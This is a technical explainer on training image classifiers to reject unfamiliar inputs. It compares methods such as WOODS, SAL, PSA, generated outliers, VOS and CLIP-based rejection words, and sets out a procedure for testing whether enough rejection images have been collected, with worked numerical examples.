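On the CIFAR-100 tests where the pool contained the same kind of unfamiliar image as the test, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the stronger of two versions of WOODS. Unfamiliar images that resembled the known classes remained difficult. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar part of the pool, SAL had an FPR95 of 24.5% and WOODS had 38.9%, even though the pool contained the same kinds of object as the test.

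How the image files are prepared also seems to matter. Du and colleagues trained SAL on a cropped version of Tiny ImageNet and tested it on a shrunken version, then did the reverse. FPR95 was 43% on the shrunken pictures and 19% on the cropped ones. These error rates are high for pictures from the same collection, which suggests that a pool from one camera or app may not train a classifier well to handle pictures from another.

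Du and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SAL comes close to the best possible detector. One term in their bound is proportional to R·(1−π)/π, where R is the lowest loss the network could achieve on the known classes and π is the share of the pool that is unfamiliar. The factor (1−π)/π is 1 when half the pool is unfamiliar, 19 at a share of 5%, and 99 at 1%. The guarantee therefore weakens as the known classes become harder to classify and as unfamiliar images become rarer.

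The proof also requires the pool to differ enough from the known images. With textures, which are very unlike the objects in CIFAR-100, the measured difference was 2.49 when half the pool was unfamiliar, well above the required value of about 0.71. Unfamiliar images that look more like the known ones would presumably produce a smaller difference. The guarantee covers only new examples of the kinds of images already in the pool.

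### Known objects in poor conditions

Wild data also contains altered images of known objects, such as a car in snow when all the labelled cars are in sunshine. WOODS tends to reject these because it is trained to reject as many wild images as possible, which moves the boundary close to the labelled images and leaves the snowy car outside.

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) showed the problem with handwritten digits. Their pool was 30% ordinary digits, 30% altered digits and 40% pictures of clothing. WOODS classified 97.9% of ordinary digits correctly but only 88.1% of altered ones. SCONE, their extension of WOODS, classified 96.5% of altered digits correctly and was slightly better at rejecting clothing. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, SCONE raised accuracy on altered images from 52.8% to 84.7%.

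WOODS requires most labelled images to have an energy below zero. SCONE changes only that limit, replacing zero with a negative margin. Suppose snow raises the energy of a car image by 4. Under WOODS, a sunny image with an energy of −1 meets the limit, but the same car in snow has an energy of 3, so the network rejects it. With a margin of −5, the sunny image must have an energy below −5, so the snowy one stays below −1 and the network accepts it.

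This works only if altered images of known objects lie closer to the labelled ones than unfamiliar images do. Bai and colleagues report that their data supports this, but it may not hold for unfamiliar images that closely resemble known objects. If a pear leaf differs less from a dry apple leaf than a wet apple leaf does, no single margin can separate the pear leaf from the wet apple leaf.

### A test on apple leaves

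Shah tried WOODS on the apple-leaf task with a pool of 1,505 leaf photographs and the 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O. The comparison below includes energy fine-tuning, which also uses the energy score but needs labels showing which training images are unfamiliar.

| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Accuracy on leaf diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, no unfamiliar images | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.934 |
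| WOODS, mixed pool | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.916 |
| Energy fine-tuning, labelled outliers | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.923 |

The gap between the last two rows was 0.19 on flowers. Both methods used the same unfamiliar training images, so most of the gap probably comes from mixing those images with unlabelled leaves. The methods also use different losses, which may account for some of it.

WOODS was also hard to train. With settings close to the originals, one of the penalties grew without limit and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah fixed this by slowing the penalties' growth, capping them, and raising the allowed share of rejected leaves from 5% to 10%. Labelling by hand would have been easier for a pool of 1,600 unfamiliar photographs.

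### Known objects hidden in public collections

Deleting the matching categories from a labelled collection does not remove every known object. *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to label every pixel of a road scene, with the standard ImageNet as the source of unfamiliar objects. A developer could delete ImageNet's categories for cabs and streetcars. But buildings and plants, which are also known classes in road scenes, appear in the backgrounds of many photographs from other categories.

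Suppose a developer has ten known classes of 1,000 images each and collects 100,000 general photographs as rejection examples. If 2% of the photographs show a known object, 2,000 images are mislabelled as examples to reject. The harm depends on how much weight each image gets in training and on whether the mislabelled images are spread over all ten classes. If they look like the correctly labelled images of their class, and no other rejection images resemble them, the ideal rejection output for an affected class is the weight of its mislabelled images divided by the total weight of its mislabelled and correctly labelled images.

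| Weighting | Hidden images spread evenly | All hidden images in one class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Half for the rejection set | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Equal weight per class | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Without weights, a class with 1,000 labelled images and 2,000 more hidden in the rejection set has an ideal rejection output of 2,000 / 3,000, so the classifier rejects it. Giving the rejection set half the total weight makes each of its images count a tenth as much as a known one. The output falls to 200 / 1,200, and the classifier no longer rejects the class. Bevandić and colleagues get a similar effect by filling each training batch with roughly equal numbers of road scenes and ImageNet pictures, so that labelled examples of each known class far outnumber hidden ones. They also use a separate output for rejection and keep the ImageNet pictures out of the loss for the known classes, so hidden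 cars cannot directly teach the network to misclassify cars.

A filter would remove most of the 2,000 known images. At the error rates Du and colleagues measured on a pool that was 90% unfamiliar, it would leave 96 known images among 72,616, or 0.13%. It would also discard 25,480 of the 98,000 useful photographs. Losing that many is not a serious problem, since 50,000 web images worked nearly as well as the much larger set in the first work on outlier exposure. But the filter discards the photographs that look most like known ones, which may be the near images the developer most needs.

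### When hidden objects look different from the labelled ones

The calculation above is optimistic for public collections because it assumes that hidden known images look like the labelled ones. A photo of an apple leaf in a general collection may have a different background, or have been taken in a different season or with a different camera. If no labelled photo looks similar, nothing in training counteracts the rejection label, and the ideal output for that photo is 1. The classifier therefore learns to reject apple leaves that aren't from the original orchard. The experiments with WOODS and SAL avoid this problem because the known images in their pools came from the same dataset as the labelled ones.

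*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (PSA), from December 2025, tests the harder case. The known classes come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the pool is Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same objects. The tests also count known objects from other collections as known, so a network cannot succeed by recognising which collection a picture came from. With CIFAR-10, outlier exposure on the unfiltered pool had an average FPR95 of 50.5%, slightly worse than the 46.0% of an ordinary classifier trained without the pool.

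Two earlier methods, UDG and ET-OOD, sort the pool by grouping its images with the labelled ones. If one known class dominates a group, every pool image in that group receives the class's label, and the remaining pool images count as unfamiliar. Both methods must therefore decide on every image, including borderline ones that the network classifies poorly early in training.

PSA can also leave an image out instead of sorting it as known or unfamiliar. After 30 passes through the labelled images, it uses their energy scores to set two thresholds. With CIFAR-10, a pool image counts as known if the network is more certain of it than of 90% of the labelled images, and as unfamiliar if the network is less certain of it than of 70% of them. PSA ignores the images between these thresholds, sorts the pool again on each pass, and finally retrains the network on the last selection.

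| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, no filter | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ET-OOD | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from leaving out the doubtful pictures. Without this step, FPR95 was 20.5%. Retraining helped PSA but made both older methods worse on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their selections contained more mistakes for the network to memorise. The gap between methods depends partly on how they score test images. With a different score, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 41.1% for ET-OOD and 32.7% for PSA.

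Too strict a filter is also harmful. When PSA selected pool images as unfamiliar only if they scored below the 1st percentile of the labelled images' scores, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose to 34.9%, compared with 13% to 16% for every cut-off from the 10th to the 50th percentile. A developer who isn't sure where to set the cut-off should probably let a few known objects through rather than discard most of the pool.

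### Checking images by hand

People can recognise a known object in an unusual photograph, which these filters cannot do, but checking by hand takes time. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, graduate students spent several months labelling ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A together. For the dragonfly class in ImageNet-A, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, which automatic filters cut to 1,452. The students looked through those and kept 80, about one in 18. They could have kept hundreds more, so a developer who needs correct pictures but not the best ones would do less work per picture.

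A filter can also reduce the work of sorting wild data by hand. If 10% of the pool is unfamiliar, a person has to look at about 10,000 random pictures to find 1,000 unfamiliar ones. At that share, about 68% of the pictures SAL's filter selects are unfamiliar, so the person would have to look at fewer than 1,500. Assuming two seconds per picture for easy cases, that would take less than an hour instead of five and a half hours.

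However, the filter misses 30% of the unfamiliar pictures, and a person who checks only its selection will never see them. The current network is worst at distinguishing these pictures from known images, so they could be especially useful in training. It makes sense to spend part of the time checking a random sample, which also provides the estimate of π.

Some pictures are hard even for a person to label. A picture of a flower with an apple leaf behind it, for example, could belong in either the known classes or the rejection set. Bevandić and colleagues found that networks trained on whole road scenes and whole ImageNet pictures did poorly when a foreign object appeared within a normal scene. They solved this by pasting small pieces of ImageNet pictures into road scenes and marking only those pieces as unfamiliar. For a classifier that gives one answer per picture, the developer has to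 decide which object determines the label and apply the same rule to both sets.

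## Can generated images or text replace collected photographs?

Generated outliers and text can replace collected photographs when the known classes are everyday objects and the unfamiliar images look quite different from them. When the unfamiliar images resemble the known classes, real photographs tend to give better results. The most successful substitute, a network pretrained on captioned images, depends on a huge collection of photographs that others have already gathered.

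### Noise

In theory, random noise can replace collected photographs. Liznerski and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a classifier trained to tell known images from uniform noise will find the region where known images are denser than a chosen level. Many older anomaly detectors that use no outliers also implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space.

Even in two dimensions, random outliers can be too few to cover the space around the known classes. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) placed two clusters of known points in a square 100 units wide and trained a network to give both classes equal probabilities on 100 random outliers. The network was still overconfident about points around the clusters when they scattered the outliers over the whole square, but it was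 confident only about the clusters when they drew all 100 from a central square 40 units wide.

The large square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so filling it equally densely would take 625 outliers. In ten dimensions, the same increase in width requires about 9,500 times as many points, and for a digit image with 784 pixels, about 10^312 times as many.

Lee and colleagues also tried noise on images, with house numbers as the known classes, but small photographs of objects or scenes improved detection more. Other easily made substitutes start from the known images. Roos, for example, mixed and shuffled digits. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead shuffled the features inside a network, which tended to help more with far images than with near ones.

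### Images from a generator trained with the classifier

If outliers near the known classes are the most useful, a second network could learn to make them. Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. An ordinary GAN ends up producing images that look like its training data. Lee and colleagues added a term to the generator's loss so that it would produce images at the edge of the known classes:

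β · KL(U ‖ P(y|x)) + log(1 − D(x))

P(y|x) is the classifier's output for the generated image x, and U gives each of the K known classes a probability of 1/K. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. D(x) is the discriminator's probability that the image is real, and β is a weight.

Suppose there are ten known classes and β is 1. A convincing 7 that the classifier labels with 91% confidence has a first term of 1.85. If D(x) is 0.5, the second term is −0.69, for a total of 1.16. Static that the classifier assigns to all ten classes with equal probability has a first term of zero, and if D(x) is 0.01, the total is about −0.01. An odd shape between a 7 and a 1 might also get equal probabilities but have a D(x) of 0.4, for a total of −0.51. This total is the lowest of the three, so the generator learns to make shapes like this one.

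Each round of training updates the discriminator, the generator and then the classifier, which learns to give every class equal probability on the generated images. This is outlier exposure with generated outliers, so the classifier has no rejection class. The table shows the FPR95 for the confidence threshold. The real outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number classifier and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

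| Known classes | Test images | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 51.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| House numbers | LSUN scenes | 53.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 86.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% |

The generated outliers beat the real ones only for CIFAR-10, where the real ones were house numbers, a poor choice. House numbers also gave CIFAR-10 the least protection of any set in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments. Where the real outliers were varied photographs, they did slightly better than the generated ones.

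The method also needed some real unfamiliar images. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 from each test collection to choose β and other settings, then reported the best test result. Both collections consisted of shrunken pictures, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark because obvious artefacts make them too easy to detect.

### Why the rejection class did worse

Lee and colleagues compared their equal-probability training with a rejection class, but they used real outliers for the comparison, not generated ones. Their text and table differ on which dataset contained the known classes. The accuracy figures match those of the CIFAR-10 classifier, which would make house numbers the rejection set.

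With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the rejection class caught 99.6% of house numbers but none of the Tiny ImageNet pictures, scenes or noise. Equal-probability training caught 99.8% of house numbers and between 3% and 11% of the others. Lee and colleagues attribute the misses to overfitting, which makes sense. If every rejection example is a house number, the rejection output can fit the training data just by detecting house numbers, and nothing in training makes it respond to a picture of a bedroom.

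Vernekar and colleagues suggest instead that the generated images may not have followed the boundary of the known classes well. That can't explain the result if the outliers were real house numbers. The comparison shows that a rejection class can fail badly with a narrow rejection set, but on the same scenes and objects, equal-probability training also did worse than training without outliers. The comparison doesn't show how a rejection class would do with good generated images.

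### Gaps in what the generator covers

Vernekar and colleagues do have evidence against the generator itself. Lee and colleagues had shown generated points all along the edge of two clusters in a plane, but they had first trained the classifier on outliers from around those clusters. The classifier could then guide the generator to regions those outliers had already covered.

When Vernekar and colleagues trained both networks together from the start, the generated points were close to the clusters but covered only part of their boundary, even after much tuning. The points were also too similar to improve detection much. Any point that is both uncertain and realistic scores well on the generator's loss, so the generator can keep producing points in the same few places and leave part of the boundary without outliers to close it off. Vernekar and colleagues expect this to be worse for images,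 which have many more dimensions.

Lee and colleagues tested an extra term that penalises generated images for resembling one another. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it lowered FPR95 from 65% to 55% on Tiny ImageNet and from 61% to 51% on scenes, but raised it from 75% to 87% on house numbers. Varied generated images are therefore not enough if they still miss some kinds of unfamiliar image.

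A generator can also make images that belong to a known class. When Lee and colleagues trained theirs on digits, it still produced some new digit-like images. If a person would read one of these as a 7, training on it makes the classifier less confident about 7s.

OpenGAN, a more recent GAN-based method, did barely better than guessing when Zhang and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Its AUROC was 0.537 on near images and 0.546 on far ones, and the scores varied widely between runs.

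### Outliers made of features

A full image contains a lot of detail that the classifier's last layer never uses. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis, 2022) skips the image and makes outliers directly in feature space, on the grounds that real outliers are often infeasible to obtain. It treats the features of each known class as a Gaussian cluster, draws random points from that cluster and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. The network then learns to separate these outliers from the features of real images.

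These outliers stay close to the known class. If a class has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical image lies about 22.6 units from the centre of the cluster, and the least likely of 10,000 random points lies only about 25 units from it. Because their directions are random, the outliers can surround the cluster, which the GAN's images did not. But they lie at the edge of an idealised Gaussian, and the real features may have a different shape.

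*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method, NPOS, finds known images whose features are far from their nearest neighbours and creates outliers around them. On 100 ImageNet classes, NPOS had an FPR95 13.4 percentage points lower than VOS. Some of that gain came from other changes, because the gap was smaller when VOS was modified to differ from NPOS only in how it made outliers. Training took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS.

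### Are they as good as real outliers?

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early, favourable comparison on object detection, in which a network finds and labels the objects in a photograph. VOS reached an AUROC of 0.887 on objects from unknown classes, compared with 0.902 for outlier exposure using photographs from Open Images, after any overlap with the known classes was removed.

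Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on image classification. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their real outliers came from 597 ImageNet categories that didn't overlap with the known classes or the unfamiliar test images. When the known classes were 200 ImageNet classes, the outliers came from the other 800 standard classes. The table shows AUROC. The NPOS figure for far images with CIFAR-10 is an average of the separate results in *AOE* (2026), which agree with Zhang and colleagues' averages elsewhere.

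| Known classes | Test images | Confidence threshold, no outliers | VOS | NPOS | Outlier exposure, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.898 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.941 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.883 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.848 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Far | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.890 |

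VOS was hardly better than a plain confidence threshold in any of these tests. A faulty implementation seems unlikely, since two of its developers are among Zhang's co-authors. VOS did better on far images with CIFAR-100, where its AUROC of 0.813 nearly matched the 0.814 for real outliers and was well above the threshold's 0.778.

Real photographs were best on near images every time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of photographs, because outliers help mainly when they resemble the test images. The 597 categories look much like Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets for both CIFAR classifiers. On far images with the ImageNet classes, real photographs did clearly worse than NPOS and slightly worse than even the confidence threshold.

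Making outliers from features can also take a lot of computing power. Zhang and colleagues could not run VOS or NPOS on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the two 24-gigabyte graphics processors they had for their ImageNet experiments.

### Mixing the features of two known classes

BootOOD makes its outliers by blending the features of two images from different known classes:

h_mixed = λ·h_i + (1 − λ)·h_j

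where h_i and h_j are the features of the two images and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method depends on a pattern called neural collapse. If training continues long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the features of each class gather tightly around one point. These points end up at equal distances, m, from a common centre and at equal angles to one another. For K classes, a blend of two of them then lies at a distance of

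m · √(1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · K/(K − 1))

from the centre. With ten classes and an even blend, this is 0.67·m. With λ = 0.9 it is 0.89·m. Mixed features are therefore always closer to the centre than pure ones, and the network learns to exaggerate the difference. During training, an extra output sorts the mixed features into several shells inside the usual distance. Wang and colleagues discard this output afterwards and detect unfamiliar images with ordinary scores such as confidence.

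A blend of a cat and a dog is a reasonable stand-in for an unfamiliar animal that resembles both. It is less obviously useful for rejecting a tax form, because every blend lies between known classes. BootOOD's results partly fit this. With 200 ImageNet classes, its AUROC on near images was 0.842, slightly above the 0.833 for a plain confidence threshold. On far images, its AUROC was 0.893, slightly below the threshold's 0.901.

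BootOOD scored 0.924 on near images with CIFAR-10 and 0.831 with CIFAR-100. Both scores are better than those of VOS or NPOS but worse than the 0.948 and 0.883 that Zhang and colleagues found for real outliers. Wang and colleagues claim to beat outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, which conflicts with the 0.883 figure. Some of their other comparisons also look doubtful. For example, they report an accuracy of only 50% for VOS on the 200 ImageNet classes, where Zhang and colleagues measured 86%.

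It is also unclear why BootOOD works. It trains the network to give unfamiliar images shorter feature vectors, and vector length was the best score for detecting them with CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100, the same score had an AUROC of 0.431, which is worse than guessing, and Wang and colleagues used a different score for their main result. Removing the training on lengths lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, so that step seems to help, but perhaps not for the reason they give.

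### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step to produce an image, usually guided by a text description. Dream-OOD (2023) combines this with the idea behind VOS. It first trains an image network so that the features of each known class line up with the diffusion model's representation of the class name. It then picks unlikely points around each class and gives them to the diffusion model in place of a description. The resulting image might show something that resembles a leaf but isn't quite one. RODEO also uses a diffusion model, but it alters existing images of known classes.

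A generated image can go straight into an ordinary rejection set, unlike a feature vector. A person can also check the images first, which is useful because some will still show known objects. But each image takes many steps to generate, so producing 100,000 of them takes far more computing than producing the same number of VOS outliers.

Generated pictures may also have a texture that distinguishes them from photographs. If all the rejection images come from a diffusion model and all the known images come from cameras, the network can separate them without looking at their content, just as it can when the two sets come from different photo collections. A developer could guard against this by also generating pictures of the known classes and labelling them as known, so that the network has to rely on what the pictures show.

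Diffusion models also need photographs for training. Dream-OOD uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned web images collected by LAION. A developer who generates a rejection set with Stable Diffusion therefore relies indirectly on those images, and can expect poor results for subjects they hardly cover, such as rare factory defects.

### Describing unfamiliar images in words

CLIP's image network and text network each turn their input into a list of numbers. Pretraining made these lists similar for an image and its own caption and less similar for mismatched pairs. Liznerski and colleagues' two phrases were "a photo of a" followed by the class name, such as aeroplane, and the catch-all "a photo of something". The rejection score is

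exp(100·s_any) / (exp(100·s_class) + exp(100·s_any))

where s_class and s_any are the picture's similarities to the two phrases. If they are 0.27 and 0.24, the score is 0.05 and the picture probably shows an aeroplane. If they are 0.20 and 0.22, the score is 0.88. The factor of 100 makes these small differences decisive.

The table compares this zero-shot method, which needs no further training, with two classifiers that Liznerski and colleagues trained on known and unfamiliar images. All figures are AUROCs for tasks with one known class each.

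| Known classes, one at a time | Trained from scratch | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 200 bird species | 0.841 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| 47 textures | 0.733 | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| Small pictures of clothing | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.947 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.984 | 0.590 | 0.960 |

For everyday objects and birds, using the two phrases worked better than training from scratch with a whole rejection set, and further training added little. For textures and clothing, collected images still helped noticeably. For digits, the zero-shot method was close to guessing, while the network trained from scratch did very well with handwritten letters as its rejection set. Web captions probably contain little information about which digit a tiny greyscale picture shows.

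Having many known classes makes the test harder. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP with the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and compared it with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. CLIP was much better on far images, but results were mixed on near ones. They caution that they could test only two simple detection scores, because most don't work with zero-shot CLIP.

### Thousands of words as a rejection class

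A single catch-all phrase is a vague description of everything unfamiliar. Fort and colleagues had instead given CLIP the names of the unfamiliar classes along with those of the known ones, which works only if the developer can guess what will turn up. NegLabel, a method from 2024, uses thousands of words from a large dictionary database and keeps those whose meanings are furthest from the known class names. The rejection score is essentially the share of the total that goes to these words:

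Σ_words exp(100·s) / (Σ_classes exp(100·s) + Σ_words exp(100·s))

This is a rejection class with several outputs, each of which comes from a word instead of training images. Suppose an apple leaf has a similarity of 0.28 to one known class, very little to the others, and 0.18 to each of 10,000 rejection words. Each word adds almost nothing to the rejection score, but together they raise it to 0.31. With 30,000 such words, the score would be 0.58, and the classifier would reject a genuine leaf unless the developer moved the threshold. Adding words therefore has much the same effect as giving a rejection set more weight.

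A picture of a pear leaf might also have a similarity of 0.28 to the known class. With the 10,000 unrelated words, its score would be 0.31, the same as the apple leaf's. If the list also included "pear leaf" and the picture's similarity to it were 0.30, the score would rise to 0.89. But "pear leaf" is close in meaning to "apple leaf", so a rule that keeps only distant words may well remove it. Removing close words protects images of the known classes from being rejected, because a word like "foliage" would match apple leaves too, but it also makes other images that resemble the known classes harder to catch.

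### What pretraining has to cover

These methods need no rejection images from the developer because CLIP has already been trained on an enormous number of them. Its training set of 400 million image-caption pairs is about five times the size of 80 Million Tiny Images, and the first experiments on outlier exposure often used only around 1% of that collection. If CLIP's training pairs include plenty of captioned tractors, it can already distinguish a tractor from a leaf, and adding the word "tractor" to a list only makes use of that ability.

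The text is not always essential. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or class labels. With only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, it beat the ordinary ImageNet classifier on both near and far images. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from good visual features, and a developer could also build an ordinary rejection class on those features.

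More text cannot make up for relevant pictures missing from the pretraining data. The phrase "a scratched screw" helps only if the image network has learned features that separate scratched screws from intact ones. Liznerski and colleagues list other cases where a pretrained network may be unsuitable, such as when the differences between classes are very subtle or a device can run only a small network. They also mention security, because attackers can inspect the inner workings of a pretrained network as easily as developers can.

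## How can you tell whether enough has been collected?

A developer has enough unfamiliar images when adding images or sources no longer lowers the miss rate on sources kept out of training, and that rate is low enough for the job. A good score on more images from the training sources is weak evidence that enough have been collected. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, some training outliers shared categories with the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turned the test into ordinary classification.

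### A test procedure

1. List the sources of unfamiliar images, counting each photo collection, website, app or camera as one source.
2. Hold out whole sources for testing, at least one of them with near images, and another source for choosing settings. Delete from the training sources any category that also appears in the held-out ones.
3. Hold out known images too, including some from a new camera or place.
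4. Train on a small number of images from all the training sources, then double the number several times.
5. Separately, keep the number of images fixed and increase the number of sources.
6. For each network, set the threshold to accept 95% of a separate set of known images. Then record the miss rate on each held-out source, and the share of known test images that the network accepts and classifies correctly.

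A random split would put photographs from the same website, often of the same objects, in both the training and test sets. The network could then pass the test by recognising the website.

The separate set in step 6 follows *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), which compares classifiers that may decline to answer. It sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores on images used for nothing else. With 1,000 such images, the share of new images from known classes that the classifier rejects will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the intended 5%.

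The rejection set should have the same total weight in every run. Otherwise, the curves will combine the effect of adding data with the effect of giving the rejection class more weight. Results also vary by chance between runs. One method that Shen and colleagues trained on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 64%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over three runs, so a developer should repeat at least the smallest and largest runs.

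### What the curves mean

If the miss rate is still falling each time the number of images doubles, more images from the same sources will help. If it has levelled off but falls when new sources are added, the developer needs more kinds of image. If neither helps and the rate is still too high, the developer can try a different method or a better pretrained network, or check whether some of the test images show known objects. If accuracy on the known classes falls along with the miss rate, the new rejection images may resemble those classes too closely.

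The network's error on the rejection images it trained on helps to show whether to collect more. Abbasi and colleagues define the quality of a rejection set partly by the largest gap between this error and the error on any possible unseen source. Nobody can measure the gap for every source, so they add up the gaps for a limited number of them. A small training error with a large gap means the set covers too little. If the network cannot reject even the images it trained on, more such images are unlikely to help.

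Another check is to add half of a held-out source to the training set and test on the other half. If the miss rate drops sharply, the network can learn the distinction and lacked only examples. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of eight networks that compare pictures with words, using 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. The average FPR95 was 74.6% with rejection words chosen for being far from the known class names, 58.6% with close relatives of each class suggested by a language model, and 13.8% with the names of the objects actually in the test. The networks' features were good enough to reject most of these images, but the first two word lists did not cover the right objects.

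### An invented example

Suppose a developer of an apple-leaf classifier has ten sources of unfamiliar photographs. The developer keeps two for testing, one with 400 photographs of pear leaves from the same orchards and one with 400 pictures that users sent by mistake, and uses the other eight for training. All the numbers below are invented.

| Training images | Sources | Pear leaves missed | User pictures missed | Apple leaves accepted and classified correctly |
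|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 42% | 12% | 89.6% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 40% | 7% | 89.7% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 39% | 4% | 89.5% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 61% | 15% | 89.8% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 49% | 8% | 89.6% |

For the user pictures, more images and more sources both help, so the developer should keep collecting. For the pear leaves, quadrupling the images lowered the miss rate by only three points, which could be chance with 400 test images, while doubling the sources from four to eight lowered it by ten. The average of the two miss rates fell from 27% to 21.5% as the images increased, but mostly because of the user pictures, so the average overstates how much the extra images helped with pear leaves.

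The developer then replaces 500 of the 4,000 images with cherry and plum leaves. This lowers the miss rate on pear leaves to 16% and the figure in the last column to 88.4%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often users photograph the wrong tree. The pear leaves are also no longer a fully independent test, because they guided the choice of new images. A final figure should come from a source the developer has not looked at before.

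### How many test images support a claim?

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent images is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. A test with no misses among 300 images supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, and a test with no misses among 3,000 supports a claim that it is below 0.1%. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so supporting the 1% claim would then take about 475 images.

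For higher miss rates, Rozumnyi and colleagues show that the standard error is at most 1/(2√n), which gives their 655 images a margin of less than 3.9 points either way. They also drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of their other test sets. The standard deviation of the miss rate across subsets was under 2 points, while the differences between test sets were several times larger. Beyond a few hundred images, the choice of test images therefore matters much more than their number.

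The 3/n rule applies only to images like those tested, and only if they are independent. Shah's test on 8,041 cars can support a very low miss rate for cars, but not for tractors. If a network tends to reject all of one kind of image or none of it, the developer should count kinds rather than images. If the network passes on all 30 kinds in a test, the upper limit on the share of kinds it would fail on is about 10%, however many photographs there are of each. With only three kinds, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%.

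Even that assumes the kinds are a random sample of what users will send. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) note in *In or Out?* that no such sample can be drawn for a test set, and they chose their own 64 classes to be difficult and varied. A sample of pictures from the classifier's own use comes closest, but it can only represent what users have sent so far.

### How many rejections are correct?

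If unfamiliar images are rare, most rejections can be wrong even when the miss rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are unfamiliar, the miss rate is 10%, and the classifier rejects 5% of known images. It then rejects 90 unfamiliar images and 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so only 90 of its 585 rejections, about 15%, are correct.

More rejection images can barely raise the share of rejections that are correct. Even if the classifier caught every unfamiliar image, only 100 of 595 rejections (17%) would be correct. Rejecting fewer known images helps much more. If a different threshold rejects 1% of known images and misses 30% of unfamiliar ones, 70 of 169 rejections (41%) are correct, but the classifier accepts 30 unfamiliar images instead of 10.

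The share of unfamiliar images matters just as much. If it were 20%, the original classifier would correctly reject 1,800 images and wrongly reject 400, so 82% of its rejections would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases because neither depends on this share.

### Known objects in the test set

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. Many of the supposedly unfamiliar images showed a known object. Sometimes the categories overlapped, as with "hayfield" in a scene collection and "hay" in ImageNet. Other times the object was incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife.

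The table lists their counts next to Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02, the most accurate ImageNet classifier they tested. The last column gives the lowest FPR95 among 21 detection methods, none of which trains on unfamiliar images.

| Test set | Images with a known object | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
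| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| NINCO | None, after checking every image | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | None, after checking every image | 65.0% |

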